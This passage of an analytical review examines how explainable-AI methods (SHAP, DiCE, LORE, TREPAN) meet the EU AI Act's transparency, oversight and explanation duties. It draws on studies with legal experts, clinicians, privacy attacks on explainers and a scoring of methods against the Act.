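In October 2025, Giannotti's group published its reading of the final Act in *AI Act, trasparenza ed explainable AI* (Tramacere, Di Vece et al., 2025), which Pedreschi and Giannotti co-wrote. They describe XAI as a fundamental support for the Act's transparency requirement and argue that it must be part of how organisations develop and use AI systems. They think Article 13 recognises the importance of explainable models and will push researchers towards more reliable methods. They also emphasise the word "correctly" in Article 14. An explanation has to suit its user and be faithful, which counts against accounts that merely sound plausible, such as the written reasoning of some generative models.

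They call Article 86 a limited remedy and not a new right. People can use it only after the decision, only against the deployer and only for some high-risk systems. They add that it will work only if the provider has already met its own duties, because a deployer will find it very hard to explain a decision if the provider has not clearly documented and justified its choices. For the same reason, they want providers to build in safeguards before a system reaches the market, so that the human overseer is not the only "hero" or the only person to blame when something goes wrong.

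The wording of the Act gives them another reason to worry, which they do not mention. Article 13 ties the required degree of transparency to the obligations in Section 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A provider could therefore argue that it has complied with Article 13 even if its customer cannot answer an applicant's request for an explanation under Article 86. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model would be wise to secure access to explanations in the contract.

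Tramacere and colleagues also separate explanation from justification, because someone can understand how an algorithm works even when its conclusions are unlawful. They want to be able to verify that the system's purpose is legitimate, that developers and providers followed the AI Act and the GDPR, and that the final decision is explainable and lawful, for instance free of unlawful discrimination. To judge whether the bank in Giannotti's story could lawfully use the former owner's debts, someone would need to know who chose to include them and why.

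Both papers treat transparency as broader than explanation methods and acknowledge that these methods have limits. Tramacere and colleagues write that XAI is not yet mature for every type of data and model. The papers differ over how necessary XAI is. Panigutti and colleagues consider it one possible way to comply, while Tramacere and colleagues think it must be built in. However, Tramacere and colleagues do not identify a provision that a provider would breach by not using XAI, so their position is better understood as a recommendation than as a legal finding.

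The Commission researchers have the stronger argument on the law, but the Pisa group is more convincing about what banks and other deployers will need when a complex model largely determines a decision about a person. Both had a stake in the answer, since the Commission had a proposal to defend and the Pisa group develops the methods it recommends.

### The transparency gap

Some researchers see a "transparency gap" between XAI and the Act. They argue that XAI researchers treat transparency as an end in itself and concentrate on explaining algorithms, whereas the Act treats it as a means to accountability and the protection of rights. An explanation method may itself meet the Act's definition of AI, so it is unclear whether assessors should treat the model and the explainer as one system. XAI researchers have also paid little attention to making datasets transparent, although the Act has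 strict rules on data.

Tramacere and colleagues largely accept the premise. They describe transparency as a means for others to hold everyone in the development chain to account for their choices. They place explanation within a cycle of development, use, analysis and redesign that includes impact assessments and reviews, and they cite CRISP-DM, an established data-mining method that requires developers to document each technical choice. This answers the charge that the group sees transparency as an end in itself. But they do not show how a provider can get an explanation method through an assessment, and they take the organisational parts mostly from existing frameworks.

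The objection fits the project's technical work better than it fits the 2025 article. In its final report, published on CORDIS, the team says the project concentrated on algorithms for extracting explanations from trained black boxes, although it also studied privacy and fairness and produced auditing algorithms.

### The project's claim of influence

The same report claims that the project helped to establish XAI requirements under the Act, and cites four publications from work with legal and ethical experts. If the claim means that the project shaped the legal text, there is little evidence for it. The Act does not require the use of XAI. Its principle of explicability comes from ethics guidelines that a Commission expert group published in April 2019, several months before the project began. The ideas of Giannotti's group could plausibly have reached the Commission through Panigutti's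 work, but she and her colleagues there argued that the draft Act did not mandate XAI.

A more modest version of the claim is credible. Tramacere and colleagues write that XAI and the Act influenced each other, and the project helped work out what designers might do to meet the Act's requirements. Much of that work remains, especially for Article 86. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) offers consumers guidance on the right to explanation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends EU guidelines that would make explanations meaningful and link them to enforcement and redress. The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include the duties to deployers and overseers, but adds none on Article 86.

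## How far explanation methods can meet the duties

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still be useless to the person who receives it. The CJEU tied the GDPR's right to an explanation to people's ability to contest decisions, and Article 86 of the AI Act requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful". To find out whether current methods meet these standards, members of the Pisa group and two legal scholars from Southampton showed example explanations to GDPR experts. They published the results in 2025 as *The explanation dialogues*, which Giannotti's grant partly funded.

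### What legal experts thought of four explanations

The researchers invented a bank that uses a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to decide on credit applications. They trained it on the South German Credit data, 1,000 loans from the 1970s, after changing marks to euros and replacing telephone ownership with electric car ownership as a sign of wealth. The model classified 81.5% of the test cases correctly. This is a modest result, because 70% of the loans in the data were good and approving every application would have been correct about as often.

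The team approached about thirty experts. Nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews of about half an hour. The experts took the role of the bank's internal legal consultant and reviewed explanations for two refused customers. The model had classed both customers as high-risk, correctly in one case and wrongly in the other. Each expert saw one global explanation and two of three local ones.

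Two of the explanations came from SHAP, which gives each feature a number for how far it pushed the model's score up or down. The global version averaged these numbers across customers. The local version showed how one customer's features had moved the score for "bad credit" from an average of 0.30 to 0.68. The third explanation came from DiCE, which lists invented customers who resemble the real one but whom the model would accept. One invented customer had an overdrawn checking account and a guarantor, which would be odd advice for the real customer, who had no checking account. The fourth explanation was a LORE factual rule with one counterfactual rule.

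| Explanation | Experts | Clear to an average person? | Gives the reasons? | Enough to contest? | Enough to check lawfulness and fairness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | Mostly no | Mostly no | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Almost evenly split | Small majority said no | Evenly split | Clear majority said no |
| DiCE | 6 | Mostly no | No agreement | Small majority said yes | Mostly no |
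| LORE | 4 | Evenly split | Mostly no | Half said no, half were undecided | No agreement |

Global SHAP did worst on understanding because it gave the customer no information about their own case. One expert also worried that its plot might wrongly suggest moving money from savings to a checking account. The local SHAP plots confused several experts, and one recommended plain text instead.

The four judges disagreed about LORE. One called it "hardly helpful", while another found it clearer than the other explanations. The way its rules were displayed may partly explain the criticism. One condition in the factual rule was "checking_account <= 0.16", and the counterfactual rule required a value above 0.50. These thresholds are on a scale from 0 to 1, so a customer could not tell what kind of account or balance would have changed the decision. The invented example in the LORE papers is much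 easier to follow because it gives the applicant's income in ordinary figures.

**Contesting.** DiCE was the only method that a majority of the experts considered good enough for contesting a decision, and the majority was small. This gives modest support to the CJEU's suggestion that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. But the experts disagreed about whether a counterfactual that the customer cannot act on is an explanation. One thought DiCE would please customers, who would learn how to improve their application, but could not see how it would help anyone detect discrimination.

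Another expert said that customers can contest a decision even if they don't understand the explanation. One interviewee was more critical and said that these explanations mostly lack the arguments a person would want to make. A SHAP value for "bad credit at this address" would have shown the man in Giannotti's story where to start, but he would have had to supply the argument himself.

No method won a majority for checking lawfulness. Two interviewees wanted the bank to add a justification, and one said that an explanation "is not meant for lawfulness" because its usual purpose is to show causes. Clearer plots would not solve this problem, because the bank would have to state which rules it had applied and why it was allowed to use the data.

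The researchers could not say that any of the four methods complied with the GDPR. The experts thought compliance depended largely on whether the explanation let people use their rights. Whether the model had been right about the customer made little difference to their answers.

*The explanation dialogues* recommends that developers combine local and global explanations, and pair plots with plain text that avoids mathematics. It also recommends that they include the reasons and motives behind the decision, and offer translations and audio for people who need them. An explanation with all of this could easily be too long to meet the CJEU's requirement of conciseness, so the paper proposes presenting it in layers, where the customer gets a short account first and can ask for more. It also warns against using one standard format for every case. Cookie pop-ups were meant to give people control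 but ended up nudging them, and a standard explanation format could do the same.

Nine people are too few to show how common any of these opinions is. Most were academics, and the researchers recruited all of them through their own professional network. The researchers also acknowledge asking leading questions. No bank customers took part, so the answers about the "average individual" are lawyers' guesses. Two of the researchers had helped develop LORE, although the results were not very favourable to it.

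The experts had these doubts even though the study favoured the methods by assuming that the bank was telling the truth. A note under the LORE rule said that it "shows the reasoning" of the system, but the rule only describes LORE's imitation of the system. LORE can give different reasons on different runs, so a less honest bank could send the customer whichever list of reasons was hardest to challenge.

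### Explanations and clinicians' reliance on advice

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers must be able to interpret a high-risk system's output and override it. An explanation could help them notice a mistake, but it could also lead them to accept one. *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) measured how much an explanation changes what healthcare workers do with a system's advice.

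The researchers recruited 31 participants online and analysed the answers of 28, of whom 20 were nurses and five were doctors. Each participant read a patient's clinical history, estimated the chance that the patient would soon have a heart attack, then saw the system's prediction and gave a second estimate. Everyone did this for two similar patients, once with only the prediction and once with an explanation from DoctorXAI, which highlighted the past conditions that had influenced the prediction. The researchers varied the order between participants.

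The main measure was the weight of advice:

WOA = |F − I| / |A − I|

Here *I* is the first estimate, *F* is the final one and *A* is the system's advice. The system predicted a heart attack for every patient in the test, so *A* was always 100%. A nurse who started at 50% and moved to 65% would score 15/50 = 0.3.

The median score was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one (p = 0.002), so at least half the participants kept their first estimate when they saw only the prediction. Yet Panigutti and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions in participants' reported trust, confidence or intention to use them. Most participants were dissatisfied with the explanation, and one doctor complained that it made the decision "lengthy and arduous". This matters for oversight because a hospital that only asked its staff whether they trusted the system could miss a real change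 in their behaviour.

The experiment cannot show that explanations cause over-reliance, because the system was right about every patient, so participants who raised their estimates were moving towards the correct answer. To test what Article 14 requires, researchers would also have to show participants wrong predictions and see whether the explanation helped them object. Panigutti and colleagues left this for later work. Other research with clinicians has found that explanations can increase over-reliance and the effort of using a system, but can also reduce automation bias and help with ambiguous cases. A provider therefore cannot assume that an explanation improves oversight, and should test it with the people who will oversee the system.

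The group later took up the complaints about presentation. In *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues treat the interface as a separate challenge from extracting the explanation, and note that researchers have paid much less attention to the interface.

### What an explainer can reveal about other people

Explanations can also affect people who never asked for one but whose records the developer used to train the model. *Evaluating the privacy exposure of interpretable global explainers* (Naretto and Giannotti, 2022) found that global explainers built as decision trees made it easier to identify those records.

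They used a membership inference attack, an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker trains imitation models on other data, compares their responses to records they were and were not trained on, and looks for the same differences in the real model's responses. If a bank had trained its model only on people who missed payments, a successful attack would reveal that a person had missed payments.

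Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2025), in *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers*, extended the work to local explainers and newer attacks. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of three datasets: one on personal income with 48,842 records, one on bank customers with 150,000 and a synthetic one with 30,000. They explained the models globally with TREPAN, which imitates a whole model with a single decision tree, and locally with LORE. Their main measure was recall, the share of training records that the attack identified as such. The table gives the results of the original attack when the attacker knew nothing about the training data except the number of variables.

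| Data | Model | Recall, attacking the black box | Recall, attacking the TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Random forest | 36% | 77% |
| Income | Neural network | 32% | 76% |
| Bank | Random forest | 65% | 85% |
| Bank | Neural network | 23% | 69% |
| Synthetic | Random forest | 78% | 84% |
| Synthetic | Neural network | 33% | 90% |

The tree increased exposure most where the black box had revealed little. A newer attack, ALOA, recognised 78% of the income records directly from the random forest, so the tree added only four percentage points.

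Recall alone can exaggerate the danger, because an attacker who labelled every record as training data would score 100%. For the income data and the random forest, 77% of the records the attacker flagged were training data when the target was the black box, and 79% when it was the tree. The tree let the attacker flag many more people at about the same error rate. How much the attacker learns also depends on the share of tested records that were training data, since random guessing would be right at that rate.

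Naretto and colleagues conclude that, for local explainers, exposure is no higher than for the black box. Results from the ALOA attack support this. When the attacker held slightly altered data from the same source, recall was lower against LORE than against the black box in all six comparisons. But with the same kind of data, the original attack did better against LORE than against the black box, by as much as 44 percentage points for the neural network on the bank data. The risk also grew as the attacker combined explanations of more records, levelling off at about 80 records.

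These attacks used LORE's local trees, but a refused applicant would normally receive only a few rules from one tree. A single explanation under the GDPR or Article 86 should therefore reveal little about the people in the training data. A provider that gave customers a working global tree to meet Article 13 would take a greater risk, which it could reduce by instead describing the model's general behaviour and error rates in the instructions.

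### Scoring methods against the AI Act

A provider that uses explanation methods still has to choose among them. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) scores ten widely used methods that work on any model. It includes DiCE and SHAP but not LORE.

They first translated the Act into technical properties in three categories: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Article 86, for example, requires an explanation to include the features that influenced the output and leave out those that did not, to stay stable when the input changes slightly, and to be short. It also partly requires resistance to manipulation. A required property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5.

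The team then gave every method a score from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT produced the first estimates from the literature, and the researchers revised all of them. For each category, they calculated

w = Σ(λ × score) / Σλ

where λ is the legal weight and each score is divided by 5. The final result is the average of the categories. A method gets zero if it does not suit the duty at all, as when a purely global method would have to explain one decision.

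SHAP's score for Article 86, for example, is 0.80. This is the average of 1.0 for faithfulness (5 out of 5 on both properties), 0.8 for robustness (4 out of 5 on both properties) and 0.6 for brevity (3 out of 5).

| Duty | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86: explanation to the affected person | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14: information for deployers and oversight | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
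| Article 11: the provider's technical documentation | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |

Anchors produces short if-then rules for single decisions, and RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build more faithful rules. Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes with one feature. By the same formula, DiCE and RuleSHAP both score 0.67 for Article 86.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why SHAP came first in one while most of the legal experts in the other thought that neither of its versions was enough to check a decision's lawfulness. Sovrano and colleagues scored the information a method extracts and deliberately left out how the provider presents it. Their score for Article 86 uses only brevity to judge whether an applicant would find the explanation clear. The legal experts looked at actual plots and rules, and many of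 their objections concerned the presentation.

Sovrano and colleagues suggest combining the strengths of different methods by keeping SHAP results in the technical file as evidence and showing people simpler rules or counterfactuals. This is sensible, but the bank would have to check that the two accounts of a decision are consistent. If SHAP attributed a refusal mainly to income while the letter to the customer mentioned only the missing guarantor, the customer could fairly ask which was the real reason.

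The ranking is also less certain than its two decimal places make it look. It held when the researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the scores from 1 to 5, which depend on judgement. SHAP's top scores for faithfulness apply to its exact version, and faster approximations can be less faithful. Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove compliance. Their results are still a reasonable guide to which methods a provider should try first.

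### Predictive and generative models

The Pisa group is fairly optimistic about predictive models, which choose between options such as granting and refusing credit. Tramacere and colleagues expect most high-risk applications to use such models, and consider existing XAI techniques and development methods a solid starting point. Developers can already add explanations with software libraries and test their quality, although the techniques are not mature for every type of data. The group still wants models that can abstain when uncertain, give causal explanations and discuss a decision with the user.

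This assessment is convincing for extracting explanations from models that work on tables of data, such as credit records, but too favourable if it also covers the explanation an applicant receives. Tramacere and colleagues distinguish extracting an explanation from presenting it in language that suits the user, and the legal experts had trouble presenting it even though explaining legal matters is their job.

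Tramacere and colleagues see no ready solution for generative models, which produce text, images or code, and regard their use in high-risk applications as a largely open challenge. Researchers are still working out what an explanation of such an output should be. Existing techniques cannot simply be applied to these models because they are more complex and their owners often keep the details secret.

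Many generative models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but Tramacere and colleagues warn that this reasoning is not always faithful. If a bank asked a model why it had recommended a refusal and forwarded the reply, the customer might receive plausible reasons that had played no part in the decision.
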